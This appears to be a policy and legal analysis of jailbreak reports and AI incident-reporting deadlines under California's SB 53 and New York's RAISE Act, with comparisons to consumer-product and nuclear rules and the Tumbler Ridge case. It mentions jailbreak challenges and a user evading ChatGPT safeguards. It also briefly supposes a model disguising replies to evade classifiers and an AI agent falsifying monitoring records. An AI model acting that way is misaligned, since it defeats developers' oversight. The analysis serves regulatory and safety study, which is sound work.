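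Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge of 3 to 10 February 2025 attracted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. The earlier bounty with ten forbidden questions had 183 active participants. These figures don't show what share of submissions was valid or how long staff took to check them. Anthropic kept a further programme that spring invite-only so that it could give timely feedback, which suggests that its capacity to review submissions was limited.

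A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) includes a true positive rate for vulnerabilities that Claude finds in other people's software. No equivalent rate appears to be public for the jailbreak reports that Anthropic receives.

More information is available about ordinary software bounties, and most of it is discouraging. Ellis (2026, *Needle problem?*) estimates that AI has made reports so easy to produce that good and bad ones have both increased about tenfold. This is an experienced observer's impression, not a measurement, but companies are acting as if something like it is true. Apple limited how many open reports a researcher could have after unvalidated AI findings flooded its queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). Google froze its open-source bounty programme (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). HackerOne had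 a record third quarter, up 22% on the second (CoinLab, 2026, *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports*).

Developers may have received fewer fake reports of jailbreaks than of software bugs, since most open programmes don't pay for jailbreaks. But an AI system can invent a jailbreak transcript as easily as a software bug, and a specialist has to spend time ruling out a fake transcript about a nerve agent.

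Developers might respond by automating more of the work. CoinLab reports that HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, already triages 70% of submissions without a human. If a developer did the same with jailbreak reports, no employee would read most of them, and it would often be unclear what the company knows about a report that only its software has read.

Duplicate reports also need more care than a bounty team would normally give them. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a security flaw, which is reasonable for a bounty. For incident reporting, though, a second researcher finding the same jailbreak is evidence that it is easy to find, and a reason to search the logs again. The duplicate might also mention an injury that the first report didn't.

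### Standard flaw reports

A better form would prevent some of these delays. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an online form for reporting flaws in any company's AI system. It accepts every kind of flaw, as Longpre and co-authors proposed in 2025, so a researcher doesn't have to work out whether a jailbreak is a security vulnerability before reporting it.

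Researchers prefer shorter, less detailed forms than developers do. The forms in the survey range from seven fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. FLARE-AI is a compromise. It has six required fields and up to about 30 in all, and it shows people only the questions relevant to their case.

The most useful question for the reporting deadlines comes at the start, where the reporter must answer yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused an incident of harm. A developer could send every "yes" straight to the people who search usage records, and let ordinary jailbreaks wait for someone to reproduce them. A "yes" shouldn't count as a reasonable belief by itself, because it is only the reporter's claim, and many reporters would give that answer for harm much less serious than either state's law covers.

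The form can also send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies, which helps when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models.

Longpre and colleagues describe FLARE-AI as a tool for coordination, not compliance, and it doesn't prepare submissions for particular regulators. They leave for future research whether it makes triage faster. It probably would, if only by reducing the number of emails asking which model the sender of a report used, but it can't make up for the lack of a chemist or for logs the company never kept.

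### Time limits in other industries

Some older safety rules limit the time allowed for investigation as well as for reporting. None of them applies to reports under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but they show how legislators or regulators could add a limit on investigation time.

| Rule | Time to investigate | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No limit stated | 15 days from discovering the incident |
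| RAISE Act | No limit stated | 72 hours from a determination or sufficient facts |
| US consumer products | Normally up to 10 working days | 24 hours from having reportable information |
| US nuclear components | Up to 60 days, then an interim report if unfinished | Up to 5 working days to tell a responsible officer, then 2 days to notify the regulator |

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial Product Hazard Reports*, a company that makes, imports, distributes or sells consumer products must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that one of its products has a dangerous defect. If the information isn't clearly reportable, the company may investigate, normally for no more than ten working days, or longer if it can show that the extra time is reasonable.

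After ten days, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) treats the company as knowing everything that a diligent investigation would have found. This constructive knowledge includes evidence the company has not read, which New York's phrase "learning facts" seems not to cover.

The ten days are a maximum. In the January example, they would end on Tuesday 19 January, because Monday the 18th is a public holiday, and the report would be due by the 20th. But the developer found strong evidence on 7 January, so its 24 hours would have started then and the report would have been due on the 8th, two days before New York's deadline.

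The rule also ordinarily allows up to five days for information to get from an employee who can appreciate its importance to the person responsible for reporting. A similar allowance might help a developer whose jailbreak team and lawyers rarely talk, but New York's entire reporting period is shorter than five days.

Nuclear suppliers get much longer. When a company finds that a safety-related component departs from its specifications, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* gives it 60 days from discovery to evaluate whether the problem could create a substantial safety hazard. If it can't finish, it must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an interim report within those 60 days, describing the problem and saying when the evaluation will be complete. NRC's *Part 21 Reports* lists one such interim report from the FitzPatrick nuclear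 plant about a relay, dated 22 January 2026.

Unlike SB 53, the nuclear rules define discovery. *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines it as completing the documentation that first identifies the departure from specifications. An inspector therefore has a specific document to look for, but the deadline also starts later for a company that is slow to document a problem. A similar definition in California would settle what "discovering" means, but it might favor developers too much if it let them decide when the documentation was complete.

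Another nuclear provision would suit AI well. A supplier that cannot evaluate a problem must tell its customers within five working days of realising this, so that they can evaluate it. A developer without a chemical weapons expert is in a similar position when it receives a report about chemical weapons, but neither state law requires it to refer the evaluation to someone who can do it.

The nuclear rule's sixty days would be far too long for a mass-casualty attack. That period makes more sense for a component that hasn't hurt anyone, where engineers have to work out what could happen. The consumer rule also covers defects before they cause injury. Reporting under the state AI laws mostly depends on whether severe harm has already happened. That can justify a shorter period, although tracing an attack to a chatbot may be harder than testing a relay.

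Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, they then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers are therefore expected to file an incomplete first report and fill in the rest by these later dates.

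### Filing early and correcting later

Because both state laws allow amended reports, a developer can file what it has, say which parts are unconfirmed, and continue investigating. In the January example, it would file in New York by 10 January and amend the report on 12 January, when it confirmed the attack.

Under both state laws, a developer "may" amend a report, whereas the federal consumer rule requires a company that has filed a full report to correct it as new information emerges. The state provisions refer to new information about a critical safety incident and don't address a developer that discovers there was no incident. Either office would probably accept a letter explaining this, but an explicit way to withdraw a report would make early filing more attractive.

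A developer has reasons to hesitate before filing. The form requires it to explain why the incident qualifies, so an early filer has to argue that its own product contributed to a disaster. In California, Cal OES or the attorney general may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office must consider sending it to the attorney general, who enforces the Act. The public can't obtain the report through a records request, but many officials could read it, and an allegation that later proves false might still harm the company.

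The consumer rule lets a company report a possible defect while expressly denying that the defect exists. Neither state law has an equivalent, but neither prevents a developer from writing that it has found supporting conversations and has not yet confirmed them. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances, so a careful early report should be safe.

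For a serious allegation with some independent support, filing early is better. If the developer turns out to be wrong, it can correct the report. If it waits, it may face a penalty, and officials may lose days in which they could have warned someone. The CPSC similarly tells companies, "when in doubt, report." That advice makes less sense for ordinary jailbreaks. The CPSC wants to hear about dangerous products before anyone gets hurt, but a jailbreak that nobody has misused is probably not reportable in either state.

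A bare allegation falls between these cases, so the developer needn't file immediately but should set a short time limit for the first search of its records. For an alleged mass-casualty attack, a day or two seems reasonable. Using the CPSC's ten working days would be a mistake in New York, where facts that emerge on the second day could make the report due on the fifth.

### What a triage record should contain

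If New York's attorney general later asked why the developer filed on 10 January and not the 7th, the best answer would be a record that staff wrote at the time. It might look like this:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 4 January, 9.10 a.m. | Triager reads the message. It names no account and includes no transcript. Triager asks the sender for both and alerts the investigations team. |
| 5 January | Team starts searching conversations about the chemical named in news reports. It cannot search accounts whose conversations the company does not keep. |
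| 7 January, 4.40 p.m. | Analysts find conversations that match the chemical and the dates. An in-house chemist thinks the answers are expert-level. Team tells the head of safety and notes a New York deadline of 4.40 p.m. on 10 January. |
| 8 January | Staff run the jailbreak 40 times on the December version of the model. It works six times. It fails every time on the current version. |
| 10 January, 11 a.m. | Company reports to both states, stating that it has not confirmed who used the account. |
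| 12 January | Police confirm the account holder's identity. Company files amended reports. |

The entry for 4 January shows why the message alone didn't support a reasonable belief, and the entry for 5 January shows that the company didn't leave the message in a queue. The number of attempts matters because "could not reproduce" might mean 40 failures or one. The record should also include the original message, the model and classifier versions that staff tested, the searches they ran, and the names of those who made each decision.

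A record like this can also count against the developer. If the chemist had read the conversations on 6 January, the same table would help prove that the report was a day late. It would still be more convincing than a timeline that lawyers reconstructed months later.

Neither state's reporting section requires developers to keep such records, though New York's office could add a requirement through its rules. The CPSC requires a full report to include a chronological account starting with the first information the company received. Nuclear companies must keep their evaluations of all departures from specifications, including those that turned out to be harmless, for at least five years and let the NRC inspect them. For AI developers, the evaluations of jailbreak reports judged harmless may be the most important to keep, because a regulator will see the company's filings but can learn why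 it closed the other reports only from its internal records.

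## The 24-hour duty when death or serious injury is imminent

The developer in the January example had several days to check the allegation, but both laws also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that are about to kill or seriously injure someone. This duty is narrower than a general duty to warn.

Under New York's clause, as published by the New York State Senate, a developer must disclose a critical safety incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that it creates an "imminent risk" of death or serious physical injury. California's clause, which Kodama and Chen quote in full, differs only in using the numeral "24".

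A risk to one person is enough to trigger the 24-hour duty. The figure of more than 50 casualties matters only for deciding whether an incident has occurred. The duty applies only if there has been an incident and it still poses a risk. If an attack is over, the attackers are in custody and all of their chemical is accounted for, the developer has to file only the ordinary report with the state.

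### Three cases

The researcher's original Monday email described a bypass that nobody had exploited, so the 24-hour duty doesn't apply, even if the jailbreak is universal and works for weapons questions. There has been no incident, and a danger that depends on an unknown person finding and using the method is not imminent in any ordinary sense.

Suppose an outsider emails a developer on Wednesday to say that a man they know used a jailbreak to get the model's help in making a nerve agent and plans to release it at a railway station on Friday. The email includes his name and account, and within an hour staff find matching conversations. The risk of death is clear, but he hasn't hurt anyone and the model hasn't deceived its developer, so none of the four listed events has occurred. On the wording of both laws, the company has no duty to call the police on Wednesday. The duty would arise on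 Friday once people had started to fall ill, if others were still in danger.

Small differences in the facts could change that answer. If the model had disguised its replies to get them past the company's classifiers, the deception part of the definition might apply. If the man had burned his hands while making the chemical, a lawyer could argue that an injury had already occurred. It would be strange for a duty to warn commuters to depend on either detail.

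The duty clearly applies to a continuing attack. Suppose the conversations that analysts found at 4.40 p.m. on Thursday 7 January also showed the attackers planning a second release that weekend. Sixty people have already been seriously injured, and more are in danger. If the analysts' findings count as discovery, the developer must alert an authority by 4.40 p.m. on Friday. New York's ordinary report is due by 4.40 p.m. on Sunday, and California's by 22 January.

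For three of the four kinds of incident, then, the developer has to warn the authorities only if harm has already occurred and further death or serious injury is imminent. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, doesn't require prior harm. If an AI agent running hospital equipment falsified the records its developer uses to monitor it, the 24 hours could start before any patient was hurt, provided the behaviour also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

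### The argument for a preventive reading

A duty to warn of imminent death seems to defeat its purpose if it usually starts only after someone has been hurt. A court might therefore read "incident" in this clause to include an attack that someone is preparing.

The clause's history gives that reading some support. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether the attorney general, who was then going to receive the reports, was the right authority to respond to an imminent threat. SB 53's author agreed to an amendment requiring developers to alert law enforcement first. The committee's example was a developer detecting that its model had "helped develop a bioweapon". Somebody can develop a weapon without using it, so the committee evidently had prevention in mind.

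But the developer's duty is to disclose "that incident", meaning a "critical safety incident" as the law defines it. The broader July definition covered stolen weights before anyone was hurt, so a developer that learned a terrorist group had stolen its model might have had to warn the police before the group used it. The September amendments removed that coverage, and with it much of the emergency duty's preventive effect.

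The bioweapon example didn't fit the July definition well either, unless the weapon had already harmed someone. The example is better evidence of what the committee hoped for than of what the words mean. Under the narrow reading, the clause would also still apply to continuing attacks and deception cases, so a court wouldn't need to stretch the definition to give the clause any effect.

Another California law expressly covers threatened events. A Government Code section reproduced by Counsel Stack requires some businesses that handle hazardous materials to immediately report "releases or threatened releases". SB 53 has no similar wording for a threatened attack, so the preventive reading is probably not the law, even though it is the more sensible policy.

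### What counts as imminent

Neither law defines "imminent", and other laws give the word different meanings. California's Penal Code defines it strictly for police officers deciding whether to use deadly force. The harm must appear to require an instant response, and a fear of future harm is not enough, however likely that harm is. But under federal hazardous-waste law, the Ninth Circuit held in *Price v. United States Navy* (1994) that a danger can be imminent if the risk exists now, even if the harm would come later.

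The reporting laws should probably be read more like the waste cases, because a mistaken disclosure does far less damage than a mistaken shooting. The clause also refers to an imminent risk, not an imminent death. Still, a 24-hour deadline suggests a danger that is hours or days away. A second attack planned for the weekend qualifies, but a vague fear that the same group might try again next year probably doesn't.

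The clause doesn't specify when the 24 hours start, but the natural reading is that they start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be after it discovers the incident. If the analysts learned of the attack on 7 January but found the plan for a second release at noon on the 9th, they would have until noon on the 10th to tell an authority.

### Whether New York requires firmer knowledge

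New York's 72-hour period can start when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief, but the 24-hour clause uses only the word "discovers". Courts often presume that different words in neighbouring provisions have different meanings. On that basis, a developer with strong but unconfirmed evidence of a continuing attack would have to tell the DFS office within 72 hours, but could wait for confirmation before telling the police.

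New York probably copied California's emergency clause and rewrote only the ordinary deadline, without intending this difference. The difference may also be small in practice. If "discovers" means finding facts that would convince a reasonable person, as it probably does in California, the two tests are nearly the same.

The developer also has to discover only a *risk*. A company can be sure that there is a risk of a second attack without knowing whether the attack will happen, so doubt about the attackers' plans is a weak reason to delay. Doubt about whether its model contributed to the first attack is a stronger reason, because without that contribution there may be no incident. But if people are still in danger, the company should call the police without waiting for its lawyers to settle what "discovers" means.

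### Who must be told

The developer must disclose the incident to an authority appropriate to it, which may be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. For a chemical attack, that could be the local police or the FBI. This disclosure need not go to Cal OES or the DFS office, and DFS would be poorly suited to receive it because it regulates banks and insurers. A single call to the right agency should satisfy both states' emergency clauses.

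Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) wrongly treats the 24 hours as a faster deadline for reporting to Cal OES. National Law Review similarly describes the 15-day window as shrinking to 24 hours, and Kodama and Chen's table gives the same impression, although their footnote quotes the correct text. Mayer Brown (2025) keeps the two recipients separate. In an emergency, a developer who made this mistake might file a form on a state portal and assume that the police knew. Cal OES's page about the portal doesn't mention the 24-hour duty.

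The authority must also be appropriate "as required by law". This probably means that the developer must follow any other law that governs whom it tells. A developer could argue that it has to disclose only if some other law already requires it to, but the clause would then add almost nothing.

### Whether the ordinary report is still due

In Counsel Stack's text, California's 15-day rule begins "Subject to paragraph (2)", which is the emergency clause. New York's 72-hour rule has an equivalent opening. A developer might conclude that telling law enforcement replaces the report to the state. The committee's September summary seems to support this, since it gives developers 15 days "unless" the threat is imminent, in which case they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

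The July analysis supports the opposite view, that developers who have alerted law enforcement "would then still have 15 days" to report to the state. This is the better reading. "Subject to" normally settles which rule prevails when two conflict, but these rules don't conflict, because a developer can alert law enforcement within 24 hours and report to the state later. If the alert replaced the report, Cal OES might never hear about the most dangerous incidents, even though it must review developers' reports and summarise them for the legislature every year.

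The emergency disclosure isn't expressly required to include the four facts that a state report must contain, so a phone call seems to be enough. A developer should keep a record of the call. Both laws exempt reports submitted to the state offices from public-records laws, but they don't expressly exempt what a company tells the police, though other rules may keep a police investigation confidential.

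### Developers' own rules for alerting police

Neither law stops a developer from warning the police when it has no duty to do so. The federal Stored Communications Act lets the providers it covers share a user's messages with the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires it. It is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbot conversations. In the case of the man with the nerve agent, whether the company called the police would therefore depend on its own policy.

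OpenAI's policy has received the most scrutiny because of a case in which the company did not alert police. In June 2025, its automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder. OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, the user carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died.

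OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that, from what the reviewers could see in June 2025, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI later found that the attacker had opened a second account. The company also told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. Such distress is a real harm, but a small one compared with failing to prevent a mass shooting.

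The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so the danger may not have been imminent in the ordinary sense when staff reviewed the account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing, and that it would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. She did not say whether anyone had re-examined accounts banned under the old criteria.

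OpenAI's public description of its policy has also become firmer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* described an earlier version under which human reviewers *could* report someone who posed an imminent threat to others. On 28 April 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* that it alerts the police when a conversation points to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It set no deadline in hours.

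OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It didn't disclose figures for earlier quarters or how many of the referrals led to arrests. In one case, it gave information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil, where police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer objects that investigators received his questions without ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027. It is also introducing milder measures, such as automatically ending a chat or pausing an account when a user fixates on violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

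Other developers' policies differ. Google's general policy on government requests for information allows it to share information if it reasonably believes doing so could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Anthropic's promise to notify governments about significant jailbreaks concerns flaws in its safeguards, not dangerous users.

| | State 24-hour duty | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's promise |
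|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An incident that poses an imminent risk | A conversation that indicates an imminent and credible risk | A significant jailbreak |
| Unexploited bypass | No | No | Yes, if significant |
| Named user planning an attack | Usually not | Yes, if the risk is credible | Only because of the jailbreak |
| Deadline | 24 hours | None stated | None stated in hours |

OpenAI's policy would cover the man with the nerve agent, but the statutory duty probably wouldn't. However, a company can change a voluntary policy or apply it badly without breaking either state's reporting rule. A large developer could make its policy enforceable by including it in its published safety framework, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, as Kodama and Chen point out.

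A court may decide that developers have a broader duty to warn. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that the company chose not to tell police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied the duty at issue to an AI company. The closest well-known precedent is probably *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten. A therapist has a much closer relationship with a patient than a chatbot company has with most users.

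Outsiders still can't judge how clear the warning signs were. OpenAI refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A journalist who obtained some of the conversations found that the attacker had learned from ChatGPT how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). Even so, SB 53's emergency clause would not have required a call in June 2025 if it had been in force, because the attacker had not yet hurt anyone.

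A 2026 Colorado bill would instead make the threat itself trigger the duty to report. House Bill 26-1255 would require social media companies that restrict a user's account to notify the user's local police within 24 hours of threats of "imminent and specific harm," according to Route Fifty's *Social media companies must respond to search warrants within 72 hours* (2026). A similar rule for AI developers would cover the planned attack on the railway station, but perhaps not the Tumbler Ridge account, since OpenAI maintains that it saw no imminent plan.

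## Whether the rules reward developers for not looking

Every reporting deadline in SB 53 and the RAISE Act depends on what a developer has discovered, determined or learned. If only actual knowledge counts, no deadline starts for a company that never opens the researcher's email. The company might benefit from leaving reports unread, narrowing its bounty programme so that fewer arrive, or not searching its usage records when one does. New York's reasonable-belief clause only partly solves this problem, because it covers only facts a company has learned.

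The opposing view is that a developer's reasons to investigate a jailbreak report far outweigh any wish to avoid a reporting deadline. If a jailbreak is helping someone make a weapon, ignoring the report leaves it open, and hardly anyone who works on safety at these companies wants that. After an attack, the victims' lawyers would ask who had read the warning. So would the hospitals and banks that buy the model, and the company's insurer before renewing its cover.

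### Penalties for failing to report

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who pays it | Large frontier developers only | Large frontier developers only |
| Who can sue for it | The attorney general only | The attorney general; the Act gives private citizens no right to sue |

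In both states, the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. The same maximums apply to a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, or breaks its own safety framework.

California's attorney general might still use the state's unfair competition law against a smaller developer that fails to report. That law covers business practices that break other laws and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The text the Legislature passed preserves remedies under existing law, which supports using the law this way, but no court appears to have considered the question.

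It isn't always obvious which companies are large developers. On 26 January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI as the only publicly known one. New York's office must publish a list of the large developers that register with it, which should make them easier to identify there.

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just qualifies as large, with revenue of $500 million. New York's legislature originally set maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster.

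### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are assumptions to illustrate the incentive, not estimates from any developer's accounts. Suppose a large developer receives a report that has a 2% chance of pointing to a reportable incident. Investigating costs $50,000. If the developer finds an incident and discloses it, it loses $20 million through cancelled contracts, lawsuits and political trouble. If it ignores a report of a real incident, there is a 50% chance that it is found out and fined $1 million.

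| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate and disclose any incident | $50,000 + (2% × $20 million) | $450,000 |
| Ignore, if only actual knowledge counts (fines only) | No violation | $0 |
| Ignore, if constructive knowledge counts (fines only) | 2% × 50% × $1 million | $10,000 |
| Ignore, constructive knowledge, with the $20 million loss on exposure | 2% × 50% × $21 million | $210,000 |

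Counting only fines, the developer in this example saves at least $440,000 by ignoring the report, whichever standard of knowledge applies. Whether "discovering" includes what a company should have found changes the saving by only $10,000. The fine would have to reach $45 million before it alone made investigating cheaper.

That comparison understates the cost of ignoring a report, because a company whose ignored incident comes to light would probably suffer the $20 million loss as well. The last row includes that loss, and ignoring the report still costs less than half as much as investigating it. With that loss included, New York's original $30 million maximum for repeat violations would have made ignoring the report cost more than investigating it, but its original $10 million maximum for a first violation would not have.

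Raising the chance of exposure weakens the incentive to ignore a report more than most people would guess. If every ignored incident came to light, ignoring the report would cost the developer $420,000, only $30,000 less than investigating. With New York's present $3 million maximum for a later violation, ignoring it would cost $460,000, slightly more than investigating.

The 2% figure is high for an ordinary jailbreak report, since nearly all of them describe a flaw that nobody has used to injure anyone. For those reports, the fines barely matter, and the main cost of looking is staff time.

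The choice is also less stark than it appears in the table, because a developer can read an email for a few dollars and then decide whether the claim deserves $50,000 of work. But reading the email also starts to create knowledge, so a company worried about deadlines would be most tempted to skip the cheapest and most useful step.

### Liability for preventable harm

The table leaves out the harm that an investigation could have prevented. If nobody had read the researcher's message in the January example and the attackers had carried out their second release, the people it hurt could argue that the developer had the warning, the logs and the ability to close the account.

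Suppose ignoring a true report costs the developer an average of $50 million in avoidable damages. If a report has a 2% chance of being true, that adds $1 million to the expected cost of ignoring it. Investigating the report then costs less than half as much as ignoring it, even if only actual knowledge starts the reporting deadline.

Under an actual-knowledge rule, the break-even point is an average of $22.5 million per true report, ignoring any other cost of exposure. A 1-in-20 chance of a $450 million judgment would be enough to reach it. If the chance of a hidden incident falls to 0.1%, the break-even point rises to $70 million, because the company has to pay for many more fruitless investigations for each real incident it finds.

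Plaintiffs are already making this kind of argument about other harms. In a suit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse. She alleges that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't follow up or restrict the user's account. Her claims include negligence and failure to warn. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), plaintiffs in another case allege that OpenAI had "actual and constructive knowledge" of dangers in ChatGPT's design. The firm calls the legal theories in such cases untested. Florida alleges in its suit that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company (Fortune, 2026).

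These are allegations, and a weapons case would raise harder questions about causation. A developer would blame the attackers, and the RAISE Act expressly preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. It would also be hard to show that reading one email would have stopped a determined group.

Still, liability gives a developer a strong reason to read a report it has received, because the email proves that somebody warned the company. It gives the developer less reason to invite reports. If the developer narrows its bounty programme and the researcher never writes, the victims have no warning to show a jury and must argue that the company should have looked for the problem.

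### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) is a well-known example of a company failing to act on a defect it could have recognised. It fitted some of its cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM dealt with complaints about the switch for years but began its recall only in February 2014, partly because staff had classified stalling as a matter of customer convenience. A compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

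The federal reporting deadline ran from when the company determined that there was a safety defect. In an earlier GM case, in 1983, a federal court had held that a carmaker can't escape its duty to report by declining to reach a conclusion. The duty also applied when a company should have determined that a defect existed. In May 2014 GM admitted reporting late and paid $35 million, then the maximum civil penalty.

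GM received outside evidence much as a developer might receive a jailbreak report. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash linked the switch to the airbags' failure. Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate, found that the company had a copy of the trooper's report in its files that year, and nobody acted on it. Some employees told Valukas they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any.

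The case shows how a determination-based duty can fail, but it is weaker evidence that companies deliberately avoid learning about problems. Valukas blamed confusion, poor communication and a lack of urgency, and found no evidence that any employee had explicitly traded safety against cost. An AI developer could fail in the same way if nobody felt responsible for the inbox that receives outside reports.

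GM's later costs support the liability argument. It paid $900 million in 2015, over 25 times the reporting fine, to settle a federal criminal case, and about $600 million through the compensation fund. However, the criminal case concerned what GM concealed from about the spring of 2012, when some of its staff understood the danger. Prosecutors did not charge GM for the earlier years, when its employees had failed to connect the evidence.

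### Research on self-reporting

Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in product safety, corporate crime and pollution. The closest model is in Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In that model, a company that must disclose whatever it learns has less reason to learn about its products' risks than one that can keep bad news to itself. This holds when companies face no liability for harm or are liable only for negligence. If companies must pay for all the harm they cause, mandatory and voluntary disclosure work equally well, because companies gain nothing by hiding the risk.

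A mandatory rule may still be better overall, since the public benefits from whatever companies do disclose. Under this model, though, legislators should expect some loss of information when they add a duty to report without a duty to investigate.

Arlen made a related argument about corporate crime in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Monitoring employees deters some crimes but also uncovers others that the company must then pay for, so heavier liability can sometimes lead a company to monitor less.

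The usual remedy is to reward companies that come forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a regulator can encourage self-reporting without weakening deterrence by charging those who report roughly what they would have expected to pay by staying silent. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) goes further. Under its audit policy, it can waive the punitive part of a penalty if a company finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days, fixes it and meets several other conditions. The policy counts a violation as discovered once any employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that one has, or may have, occurred.

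In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under that policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Their later paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance. This evidence is encouraging for self-reporting, but it comes from an industry that regulators inspect, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect AI developers.

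The EPA's bargain would also be hard to copy in California, because SB 53 doesn't fine developers for having an incident, so a developer that reports on time already pays the state nothing. Most of the $20 million in the calculation comes from customers, courts and politicians, and the state can't reduce that part. It could instead fine a company less for searching promptly and missing something than for never looking. Both laws let the fine depend on the severity of the violation, so a court may already be able to do this.

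### Wilful blindness

A company cannot always escape an actual-knowledge rule by refusing to look. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat people who deliberately avoid confirming a fact as though they knew it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the doctrine applies only if the defendant believes there is a high probability that the fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

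Suppose the developer's triager reads the researcher's message, recognises an account the company banned in December and tells a manager that the attackers probably used the model. If the manager replies, "Don't open the logs", both requirements are probably met, because the manager suspects the truth and has acted to avoid confirming it. New York's deadline might already be running on those facts anyway.

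The developer in the calculation is much safer. A 2% chance is not a high probability, so a company can deliberately ignore the report without being wilfully blind to the incident. The doctrine also applies poorly to general policies. A company that narrows its bounty programme does so deliberately, but without believing that any particular attack has probably happened. Deleting logs after 30 days may be good privacy practice, though deleting them the day after a credible warning would look much more like wilful blindness.

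*Global-Tech* was a patent case, and neither state's courts have had to decide whether the doctrine applies to these reporting laws. California has a broader rule that could help the state. Under Section 19 of its Civil Code, a person has constructive notice of a fact if they know enough to make a prudent person inquire and the inquiry might have revealed it. That rule doesn't settle the issue, because it concerns notice and SB 53 refers to discovering. But SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a reading that rewards developers for leaving reports unread would work against those purposes.

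### Safety frameworks and public statements

The safety framework that a large developer must publish and follow may be the best protection against deliberate ignorance, because it can make not looking itself a violation. If a framework promises that trained staff will read every safety report within a day, the company breaks the law by leaving one unread, even if the report turns out to be false.

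The fine then no longer depends on the 2% chance of a real incident. If the fine for breaking the framework is $1 million, a 45% chance of getting caught would make the expected fine equal to the $450,000 cost of investigating. The chance of getting caught for ignoring one email is normally far lower, but a researcher could raise it by publishing the email and saying that the company didn't reply.

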